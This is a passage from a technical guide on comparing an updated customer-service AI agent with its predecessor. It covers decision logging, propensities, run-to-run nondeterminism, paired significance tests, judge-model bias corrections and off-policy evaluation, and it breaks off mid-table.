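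Even with a complete record, a replay may not reproduce the same text. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance, because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. The paper therefore reports how often a replay matches the original action. The shop can still explain a past decision without an identical rerun. For this, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) requires only that the operator keep the inputs, configuration, tool interactions and checks that led to the result.

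### The probability of the action

A *propensity* is the acting policy's probability of choosing the action it took. Evaluators later use it to weight each record when they estimate how a candidate would perform, so a wrong propensity distorts the estimate.

The shop must record this probability when the agent acts, because it depends on the context, version and settings at that moment, and on any rule applied afterwards. On MSN, editors sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking a story in place. A log that pairs the editors' story with the probability of the system's choice is wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by overriding 10% of the training actions, the two performance estimates differed by a factor of 3. The shop should therefore store both the action the agent proposed and the one that took effect.

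It may seem that the model already supplies the propensity. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some services return a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of one exact text, but the agent can express the same action in many texts. If *Y* is the set of all texts that amount to a refund in context x, then

P(refund | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every y in *Y*

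*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the probability of a text into the probability of the action and the probability of the wording given that action. Suppose the agent pays a refund in 60% of such cases and uses this exact wording in one refund out of a thousand. The text then has a probability of 0.0006, but the shop needs the probability of the refund, 0.6, which is a thousand times larger.

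Looking only at the first token doesn't solve the problem. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had models choose between the labels "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES", each of which takes several tokens. In rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more likely as a whole.

Reasoning causes a larger error. Once the agent has written "the rules allow this, so I will refund her", the refund call may have a probability of 0.99. But if the agent started again from the same context, it might decide to refund her only 60% of the time. The correct propensity is 0.6, because it averages over everything the agent might have written before acting.

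The shop could instead run the old agent many times on the same context and count the refunds. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a general version of this method, which groups sampled outputs by meaning and uses each group's share to estimate its probability. Twelve refunds in 20 runs would give an estimate of 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11. But if the agent takes an action only once in a thousand times, 20 runs would include no examples of it 98% of the time, and the estimate would be zero for an action the agent had actually taken.

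A deterministic agent has a propensity of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action, so if it always asks for a photograph of a cracked lamp, its log will never show what follows an immediate refund. Agarwal and colleagues solve this by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, the system picks uniformly at random from k permitted actions, and otherwise it follows the usual policy. The usual action then has probability 1 − ε + ε/k, and each alternative has probability ε/k.

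Suppose the shop's rules allow either asking for a photograph or giving an immediate refund for damaged goods under $50. With ε = 0.1, the shop follows the old agent's proposal 95% of the time and takes the other action 5% of the time. If the shop records the proposal, it knows exactly how likely the final action was given that proposal, even when the old agent is itself random in some unknown way. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also relies on the fact that whoever designs the random choice knows its probabilities.

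MSN set ε at 33%, which is reasonable when a bad choice only loses a click. The shop would want a much smaller value, and it should never randomly pay refunds that its rules forbid. The log therefore can't show what would happen after those refunds, however long the shop collects data.

### Waiting for the outcome

The outcome often arrives long after the decision and through another system. A customer may complain within minutes, but a bank may take weeks to report a disputed payment. Agarwal and colleagues give each decision a key, attach later results that carry the same key, and wait a fixed time before using any record (ten minutes for clicks on MSN). When they let the clicks on two popular articles arrive before the rest, the performance estimates differed by a factor of 1.3.

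The shop might wait 30 days and record the date the wait ends. Otherwise, "no second claim" could mean that the customer made none or that it's too early to know. The shop should attach the outcome only to the action that took effect.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes in the software around the models. The API (the interface that other programs use to reach the models) and the systems that run the models were unaffected. A log that identified the agent only by its model would not have recorded any of the three changes.

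| Change | In force | Where it applied | Fields that isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sessions that kept the default | Effort setting, and whether the user chose it |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | Time since the previous turn, and exact context |
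| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Sessions with the new system prompt | Hash of the system prompt |

Two of these faults were active at once from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic writes that the changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, the company struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product.

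If each record included the effort setting, an investigator could compare medium-effort and high-effort sessions from the same days. People who choose high effort may have harder tasks, so replaying the same stored requests at both settings would be better.

The length instruction is harder to isolate by date because it arrived on April 16 together with a new model, Opus 4.7, and either could have caused a change that day. However, Opus 4.6 ran both with and without the instruction, and none of the three faults was active between April 10 and April 16. An investigator with prompt hashes could compare Opus 4.6 sessions from those days with sessions from the next four days. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic later found the problem by removing prompt lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models.

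The caching bug appeared only in resumed sessions. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or internal use, and took more than a week to confirm the cause.

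A replay that sends turns back to back would also miss the bug, because no session would sit idle for an hour. The replay would have to use the recorded times as its clock. The context field could reveal the bug directly, since every turn after the user's return would contain only the latest block of reasoning. But the software instructed the API to discard the earlier blocks, so a log of the messages alone could look complete. An operator needs the text that remains after such deletions, or at least the instructions that caused them.

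Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The assignment field should therefore list every experiment a session belongs to, even ones that seem irrelevant.

### Published standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI cover much of the record described here, but they are unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June so they could develop at their own pace. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21.

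The default settings don't produce a replayable log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes messages, system instructions and tool definitions optional, and the logging software may let users shorten the messages. A team that accepts the defaults would log the model's name and token counts but not its input text.

OpenTelemetry's list of field names, *Gen AI*, has no entry for a propensity or for the effort setting that Anthropic changed. It does have one for the number of reasoning tokens, which might have fallen when Anthropic lowered the default effort. To log the assignment, the shop can borrow fields from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, which records the variant a session received, the version of the rules that chose it, and whether the choice was random. The shop would have to add a field for the probability of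 that assignment.

### A record for one refund request

The table below shows a sample record for the cracked lamp, assuming the shop uses the random choice described above. The last column gives the OpenTelemetry name where one exists.

| Field | Entry | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and time | Conversation 9107, turn 1, October 12, 14:03:07 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Time since previous turn | None, new conversation | None |
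| Context the old agent received | Full text, after retrieval and shortening | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Raw material | Customer's message, customer notes and order as of 14:03:07, refund rules version 31 | None for the whole set |
| Versions | Old agent 12 and candidate 13, each with hashes of its prompt and tools | `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Models | Exact name requested and exact name returned, for each agent | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
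| Settings | Temperature 0.7, effort medium by default, for both agents | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, none for effort |
| Assignment | Old agent acts, candidate runs in shadow, no other experiments | `feature_flag.result.variant` |
| Old agent's tool calls | Order lookup and refund rules, with arguments, full results and times | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Old agent's proposal | Ask for a photograph, with the full message | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
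| Action that took effect | Ask for a photograph, no override | None |
| Permitted actions and propensity | Ask for a photograph or refund, 0.95 for the action taken | None |
| Candidate's tool calls | Order lookup from the snapshot, then a $40 refund call that the interceptor stopped | Same as the old agent's, with an added shadow label |
| Outcome of the action taken | Photograph received after 17 minutes, $40 refunded on October 13, no second claim by November 11 | None |

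## Telling real differences from random variation

An agent often handles the same request differently on another run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. So when the shop's log shows the old agent asking for a photograph and the candidate paying a refund, the update may not have caused the difference. The old agent might also have paid on a second run.

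This variation doesn't disappear in large samples. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. With identical settings, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. If two versions each run once and score two or three points apart, the difference could easily be chance.

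### Why the answers vary

The most familiar cause is sampling, in which the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, but Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation there as at normal settings. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

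Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, so a customer may get a different answer because the server was busier. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. Making the arithmetic independent of batch size reduced this to one. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the same change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

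Caching can also change what an agent does when given the same input. Servers usually store their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins the same way, which saves a lot of computation for agents that resend a growing conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes 80 tool-using tasks run with and without caching, at temperature 0 and one request at a time. Repeated runs without caching matched in every token, but turning caching on changed the agent's path in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and its numerical format.

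Tools also add variation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small changes in what tools return can lead an agent to take different steps even if the model is deterministic. Giving both agents the same snapshot of the shop's records removes much of this variation, but not the part that comes from live services such as the courier's tracking.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the shop serves customers at 0.7, testing both agents at 0 won't reliably show how they perform for customers.

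### Running the old agent twice

The shop can't remove the variation, so it has to measure it. The *noise floor* is how often the old agent gives different results when it runs twice on the same request.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) is the model for separating real differences from noise. It sent every request to three copies of a service, one running the new code and two running the same old code. Differences between the two old copies had to be noise, such as timestamps or random numbers. Diffy counted how often each part of the response differed between the two old copies and between old and new. If the two rates were roughly the same, it ignored differences in that part. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* notes that Diffy's original author now maintains a version called Opendiffy.

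The shop can do the same by adding a second old agent to the shadow run. This copy should use the same queue, snapshot and interceptor as the candidate, so that any differences these cause also count towards the noise floor. Suppose that on 10,000 requests the two old agents act differently 400 times, while the acting old agent and the candidate act differently 700 times. The noise floor is 4%, and the candidate's disagreement rate is 3 percentage points above it. The shop still can't tell which 300 of the 700 differences came from the update.

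Subtracting the noise floor can also hide a real change. Suppose the old agent pays a refund on some kind of request with probability p, and the candidate pays with probability q. Two runs of the old agent disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the old agent and the candidate disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If the old agent never pays, this equals q, as it should. But if the old agent pays half the time, the result is zero whatever the candidate does. For example, a candidate that always pays would disagree with the old agent in half of the cases, as often as the old agent disagrees with itself. Diffy's rule has the same problem.

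To fix this, the shop can also run the candidate twice and subtract the average of the two agents' noise floors from the rate at which they disagree. That leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the two agents pay equally often. For the always-paying candidate it is 0.25. The shop should also compare the two agents' total refunds, because a small difference between p and q becomes much smaller when squared.

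The shop can also use the second old agent to check its statistics. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice on questions about self-interested behaviour and compared the two samples. The analysis wrongly reported a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, about what a 5% false alarm rate should give. If the shop's analysis often finds a "regression" between two copies of the old agent, its error bars are too narrow.

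### Text, meaning, action and result

The noise floor depends on what counts as a difference. The table shows four levels at which the shop could compare its agents.

| Level | Example of a difference in the lamp case | How to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Please send a photo" and "Could you share a picture?" | Exact match |
| Meaning | Asking for a photograph and asking whether she wants a replacement | A judge model or a reviewer |
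| Action | Making no payment and calling for a $40 refund | Tool names and the arguments that matter |
| Result | Ledger unchanged and ledger showing $40 paid | Final state of a copied environment |

Reply text is nearly useless for testing whether two agents really differ, because the same agent rarely words a reply the same way twice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks with simulated tools. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools. Tool sequences were much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69.

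Yagubyan found no clear relation between differences in arguments and whether the agent completed its task, since most of the differences were harmless, such as a different date format. But the refund amount is also an argument, so the shop should still compare it and the order number exactly. It should ignore the free-text reason for the refund.

Results are the most meaningful level to compare, because two agents can reach the same result by different steps. One may check the refund rules before the order details and the other after, and both then refund $40. But in a shadow run the candidate's result exists only in a copy or a simulation, so the shop often has to compare actions instead.

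The noise floor also varies by type of request. In Yagubyan's tests, argument similarity was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. A single floor for all conversations would make the candidate look too different on vague complaints and too similar on simple order lookups, so it is better to calculate a separate floor for each type.

### Disagreement doesn't show who is right

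Suppose the shop has established that the candidate really acts differently in 3% of conversations. It could be fixing mistakes, making new ones, or both. A 7% raw disagreement rate shows only that the two agents' error rates differ by at most 7 percentage points, in either direction.

Answers can differ even when quality does not change. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

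A better average can also hide new mistakes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, checked six updates of small open models for answers that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. In one set of short programming problems, the old models solved 121 to 296 of the problems analysed, depending on the update, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict such failures from the new model's confidence, or from how far the update had shifted the model's outputs. Some of these signals helped on some tasks, but none worked best across all tasks and updates.

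An agent's disagreement with itself across repeated runs is slightly more informative. Yagubyan's agents completed 90% of tasks in the settings where their tool sequences were most consistent and 61% in the others. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that agreement on the second action predicted a correct answer barely better than chance, while agreement on final answers did somewhat better. An agent can also be wrong in the same way every time. Reviewers can reasonably use self-disagreement to choose which conversations to read first, but someone still has to decide which agent was right.

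### A paired test on 10,000 conversations

Suppose reviewers check both agents' first actions in 10,000 conversations against the shop's rules, with these results:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent right** | 9,630 | 110 |
| **Old agent wrong** | 60 | 200 |

The old agent was wrong in 260 conversations (2.6%) and the candidate in 310 (3.1%). To decide whether this gap could be chance, the shop should look only at the 170 conversations in which exactly one agent was wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, with about 85 on either side. The standard test, called McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

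z = (110 − 60) / √(110 + 60) ≈ 3.8

Here z is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. If the agents were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 8,000 such comparisons.

The usual formula for two separate groups gives a much weaker result. It adds the variances of the two error rates:

z = (0.031 − 0.026) / √((0.026 × 0.974 + 0.031 × 0.969) / 10,000) ≈ 2.1

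A gap of this size would occur by chance about once in 30 comparisons. This formula uses the same data but ignores that both agents handled the same conversations.

The 200 conversations that both agents got wrong explain the difference. If the agents' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about eight conversations. Instead, some requests are hard for any version, perhaps because the customer describes the wrong order. A sample with more hard requests raises both error rates and leaves the gap between them alone. Miller writes the variance of the paired difference as

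Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two agents tend to fail on the same requests. For a single conversation, the two variances add up to 0.0554, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.0170. To get the same precision from separate groups, the shop would need about 33,000 conversations for each agent.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.24 to 0.76 percentage points, or 240 to 760 extra mistakes a week at the shop's volume. Whether that matters depends on the kind of mistake, since an unnecessary request for a photograph does much less harm than a forbidden refund.

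This test needs no separate correction for the noise floor. When an agent is unpredictable, chance adds conversations to both of the cells where only one agent is wrong. These extra conversations make the test less sensitive, but if the agents are equally good, they balance out on average and don't favour either one.

This test also saves a lot of reviewing. If both agents take the same action, they are both right or both wrong, so the conversation doesn't affect the comparison. Reviewers therefore need to grade only the 700 conversations in which the actions differed. They would get the same counts of 110 and 60, and the same z, but they wouldn't learn either agent's overall error rate.

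If the test finds no difference, the shop should ask how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan reports this as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With 85 conversations in each cell instead of 110 and 60, the bound would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the candidate might still make up to 200 more mistakes a week.

Running each agent several times on every request also improves precision, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. The shop has plenty of conversations, so it should usually add more of them and save repeated runs for small collections, such as last year's known fraud attempts.

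These calculations assume that the shop chose one comparison beforehand and made it once. If it tests twenty kinds of request, or checks the total every morning until something looks significant, it will get more false alarms.

### Several conversations from one customer

The paired test also assumes that conversations are independent. They are not independent when the same customer writes more than once, because an agent that misunderstands the customer's problem on Monday will probably misunderstand it again on Tuesday.

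Suppose 40 of the 110 conversations that only the candidate got wrong came from one wholesaler with a damaged shipment of lamps. The shop then has one piece of bad news about the candidate, repeated 40 times. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

Here c is a customer and i is one of that customer's conversations. The difference d is 1 if only the candidate was wrong, −1 if only the old agent was wrong, and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is its average. Counting the wholesaler's 40 errors separately adds about 40 to the sum under the square root, while treating them as a cluster adds about 40², or 1,600. Clustering therefore more than triples the standard error and lowers z from 3.8 to 1.2.

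With one customer this dominant, even the clustered formula is only a rough guide, so the shop should check the result without the wholesaler. That leaves 70 errors against 60 and a z of 0.9, which means almost all the evidence against the candidate came from that one customer.

Effects of this size also occur in real data. Miller found that clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests with related questions were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as the ordinary ones. Another method is to resample whole groups, as Kaplan does with rephrasings of the same question. The shop would draw customers at random with replacement, keep all of each customer's conversations together, and recalculate the gap thousands of times. Clustering by customer still misses events that affect many customers at once, such as a courier strike, so the shop may want to group by day as well.

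### When a model does the grading

Reviewers can check 700 refund decisions, but they probably can't check the tone and accuracy of 10,000 replies after every update. Operators therefore often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades outputs.

The judge's random errors are usually a minor problem. When Kaplan had a judge label 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and most of the noise in the comparisons came from the models under test. Systematic errors are worse, because adding conversations doesn't reduce them.

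Judges can favour longer or more polished replies regardless of whether they are correct. This could count against the shop's candidate, because its shorter instructions may make it write shorter replies. Suppose the two agents are equally good, and each is wrong in 60 conversations where the other is right. If the judge also marks the candidate wrong in 50 conversations where both are right, because the candidate's replies seem abrupt, the counts become 110 and 60. The paired test then gives a z of 3.8 even though the agents are equally good.

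A judge can also favour outputs from its own model or a related one. *Play Favorites* (2025) proposes a statistical method to measure this bias. If the candidate's model comes from the same company as the judge and the old agent's doesn't, the candidate may get an unfair advantage. A judge from a third company is safer, though it can still have other biases.

The examples in a judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the judge's sample answers were labeled "yes". When most were, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which raised measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points. Using mostly negative examples had no comparable effect. The experiment covered only one judge and one answering model, but balancing the examples takes almost no effort.

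Kaplan argues that biases cancel when the same judge grades a model before and after a change, provided the judge treats both versions alike. This is a good reason to keep the same judge throughout. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that when a newer version of a judge replaced the old one, it got some grades wrong where the old one had matched human graders. But the biases don't cancel when the update changes something the judge is biased about, as with the shorter replies.

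A judge's false flags can hide a rare fault. Suppose the candidate pays 10 forbidden refunds in 10,000 conversations. A judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations will produce about 209 flags, of which 200 are false. If the old agent pays no forbidden refunds, it will still get about 200 flags. The number of false flags varies by about 14 from one sample to the next, so the nine extra flags could be due to chance.

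The judge is still useful here as a filter. Reviewers can read the 209 flagged conversations instead of all 10,000 and find nine of the ten forbidden refunds. If the shop can write its refund rules as code, an ordinary program would work better than the judge. Neither method helps if the fault is so rare that it never occurs in the sample.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

To correct a judge's estimate, the shop can have people grade a random subset of the same conversations and measure how far the judge is off. A common way to do this is *prediction-powered inference*. Let p̂ be the share of conversations that the judge marks wrong among those without human labels. In the m conversations with labels, let Ŷ be the judge's grade and Y the reviewer's, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The corrected error rate is

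θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Suppose reviewers grade 500 of 10,000 replies for any factual mistake, and the judge marks 12% of the other 9,500 as wrong. Among the 500, the judge marks 58 as wrong and the reviewers mark 48. The judge therefore overcounts by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, and subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected error rate of 10%.

The uncertainty has one part from each set of conversations:

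Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m

If the judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18 of the 500, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 1.3 points, so adding the judge's grades reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of labels would. Without the correction, the judge's 95% interval would be 11.3% to 12.7%, which is narrow but excludes the corrected estimate.

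Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested such corrections on real human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Their two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, often disagreed with people. In three of six cases, the 90% intervals from uncorrected grades *never* contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. Preferences are more subjective than refund rules, so a judge with clear rules to apply should do better. (Kaplan's judge matched reviewers on 71 of 72 replies when it only had to say whether a model had refused a harmful request.)

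An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of real faults it catches, and its specificity q₀, the share of good replies it passes:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing, so small errors in q₀ and q₁ can cause large errors in the result. On the chatbot data, this method's intervals were about three times as wide as those from the best methods.

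When a fault is rare and the judge has graded many more conversations than people have, prediction-powered inference improves on human labels alone only if the judge disagrees with reviewers less often than the fault occurs. For the forbidden refunds, the judge disagrees with reviewers about 2% of the time and the fault occurs 0.1% of the time, so the estimate would be much noisier than one from human labels alone. A refined version called PPI++ weights the judge's grades by how informative they are, and in this case the weight would be close to zero.

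The number of human labels also matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that reports corrected results only with at least 15 labels. That is a bare minimum. If the error rate were 3%, 15 random conversations would probably contain no mistakes.

To compare two agents, the shop should apply the correction to the difference between their grades. The judge may be biased against only one agent, so reviewers need to grade both agents' replies in the labelled conversations, without knowing which agent wrote which. Suppose the judge puts the candidate's error rate 2 percentage points above the old agent's. In the 500 labelled conversations, the judge counts 11 more errors for the candidate than for the old agent, while the reviewers count only three more. The judge therefore overstates the gap by eight errors in 500 conversations,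 or 1.6 points, so the corrected gap is 0.4 points. If the judge's difference and the reviewers' were one error apart in 20 of the 500 conversations and matched in the rest, the 95% interval would run from about −1.4 to 2.2 points. To tell which agent was better, the shop would need more human labels, even if the judge graded many more replies.

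## Estimating outcomes the old agent never produced

Suppose the shop counts a conversation as a success if the customer doesn't complain again within 30 days. The log contains that outcome only for the old agent's actions. Estimating the candidate's success rate from such records is called *off-policy evaluation*, because it uses outcomes from one policy to evaluate another.

### What needs no model

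Suppose the two agents take the same action on 93% of requests, and 90% of those conversations succeed. The candidate would have had the same success in them. In the other 7%, its actions might all have failed or all have succeeded, so its overall success rate lies between

0.93 × 0.90 = 83.7%

and

83.7% + 7% = 90.7%

Apart from sampling error, this interval is always as wide as the disagreement rate, so collecting more conversations doesn't narrow it. The old agent's success rate always falls inside the interval, so the bounds alone can never show which agent is better. For example, if the old agent succeeded in 60% of the disputed conversations, its overall rate is 87.9%, and the candidate's could be anywhere from 4.2 points lower to 2.8 points higher.

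The limits become more useful when reviewers can identify some failures from the action alone. Suppose the candidate refunds the wrong order in 4 of the 7 points. Those are failures whatever the customer does next, so the upper limit drops to 86.7%. The shop can then reject the candidate without estimating anything else.

For whole conversations, the agents have to match at every step. If the agents diverge at some point in 26% of six-step conversations, as in the earlier example, the interval is 26 points wide.

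Even these bounds need one assumption, that the outcome depends only on the request and the action, not on which agent took it. This assumption can fail. If the candidate takes 40 seconds longer to issue the same refund, some customers may give up. If both agents pass a customer to a person but the candidate writes a worse summary, they haven't really taken the same action. And if word spreads that the shop now refunds broken lamps at once, more people may claim for them, which no log of the old agent's conversations would show.

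### Reweighting the old agent's records

The shop can learn more if the old agent sometimes does what the candidate would do. *Inverse propensity weighting* gives more weight to the records where the two agents match, so that the old agent's log resembles one the candidate might have produced.

Let π(a|x) be the old agent's probability of taking action a on request x, and π\*(a|x) the candidate's. The candidate's success rate is

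V(π\*) = E_x [ Σ_a π\*(a|x) × E(y | x, a) ]

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a|x) gives

V(π\*) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) × (π\*(a|x) / π(a|x)) × E(y | x, a) ]

The old agent's records already occur with probability π(a|x), so this is the average of w × y over those records, with w = π\*(a|x) / π(a|x). The estimate from n records is therefore

V̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i y_i

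Suppose the old agent escalates a certain kind of complaint to a person with probability 0.1 and issues a refund with probability 0.9, while the candidate does the reverse. The shop has 1,000 of the old agent's records.

| Action | Old agent | Candidate | Weight | Records | Successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 100 | 90 | 810 |
| Refund | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 900 | 630 | 70 |

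The old agent succeeded in 720 of the 1,000 conversations, or 72%. The weighted successes add up to 880, so the estimate for the candidate is 88%.

The probabilities in this example are the same for every request, but they usually vary, so each weight has to use the probabilities for its own request. If the old agent mostly escalates easy complaints, its escalations will succeed more often than the candidate's would, and weights based on overall rates would not correct for this. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, the log must also contain anything that influenced both the old agent's choice and the result.

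Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,000² / (100 × 81 + 900 / 81) ≈ 123

The 1,000 records have an effective sample size of only about 123 because nearly all the information comes from the 100 escalations. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) rejects any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the records. The shop's is 12%, so its estimate passes.

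### Actions the old agent never takes

The weights work only if the old agent has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take on each request. This is the *overlap* condition, also called support or positivity:

if π\*(a|x) > 0, then π(a|x) > 0

Suppose the candidate instead escalates 70% of these complaints, refunds 10% and offers a replacement for the other 20%. The old agent never offers replacements, so none of the same 1,000 records contains one, and the formula in effect counts every replacement as a failure. The estimate is now 70%. The average weight is a sign of this problem, because it is 0.8 when it should be close to 1.

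A better formula wouldn't help. Two shops with the same old agent could have identical logs even if every replacement would succeed in the first shop and fail in the second. The candidate's true success rate would be 90% in the first shop and 70% in the second. Any formula would give both shops the same estimate, so it would be wrong by at least 10 percentage points for one or both of them. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a lower limit on the error of any estimator, even one that knows both policies' probabilities.

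A deterministic old agent is the extreme case, because it overlaps with the candidate only where the two agree. The shop is then left with the earlier interval, from 83.7% to 90.7%.

The shop could instead change the candidate. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) considers limiting a new policy to actions the old one sometimes took. Here, that would mean releasing the candidate with replacements switched off. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues propose another option in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021). The shop could try replacements on a few real customers and use the log for everything else.

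Logs from earlier versions may also supply the missing outcomes. If version 10 of the agent offered replacements and version 12 doesn't, the shop can combine their records and divide each one by the average of the two versions' probabilities, weighted by how many records each version supplied. Then only one of the versions needs to have taken the action. Dividing each record by its own version's probability is riskier, and its variance is never lower than that of dividing by the average. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which one old policy resembles the new one and another differs sharply. When each record is divided by its own policy's probability, discarding the second policy's data reduces the variance from 64.27 to 4.27, because its few heavily weighted records add more noise than information.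 However, if customers or products have changed since version 10, its outcomes may no longer apply.

Fixed rules sometimes create natural comparisons. Suppose a shop's old agent refunds damaged goods under $50 at once and asks for a photograph above that. A $49 lamp and a $51 lamp are nearly the same request, so the difference in outcomes shows the effect of an immediate refund near the limit. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for deterministic policies. It assumes that average outcomes change smoothly near the boundary. To evaluate any other policy, it also assumes that the difference in average outcomes between two actions is the same for everyone. The smoothness assumption is reasonable if the shop wants to raise the limit to $55, but a constant difference would be a poor assumption for a $500 order,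 which is much more attractive to someone making a false claim.

### Less variance, more bias

In the escalation example, the basic weighted estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from 72% to an impossible 104%. The main alternatives reduce the standard error but can introduce bias. The table shows their results on the same 1,000 records.

| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error | What it trades away |
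|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weighting | 88% | 8.1 points | Precision, to avoid bias |
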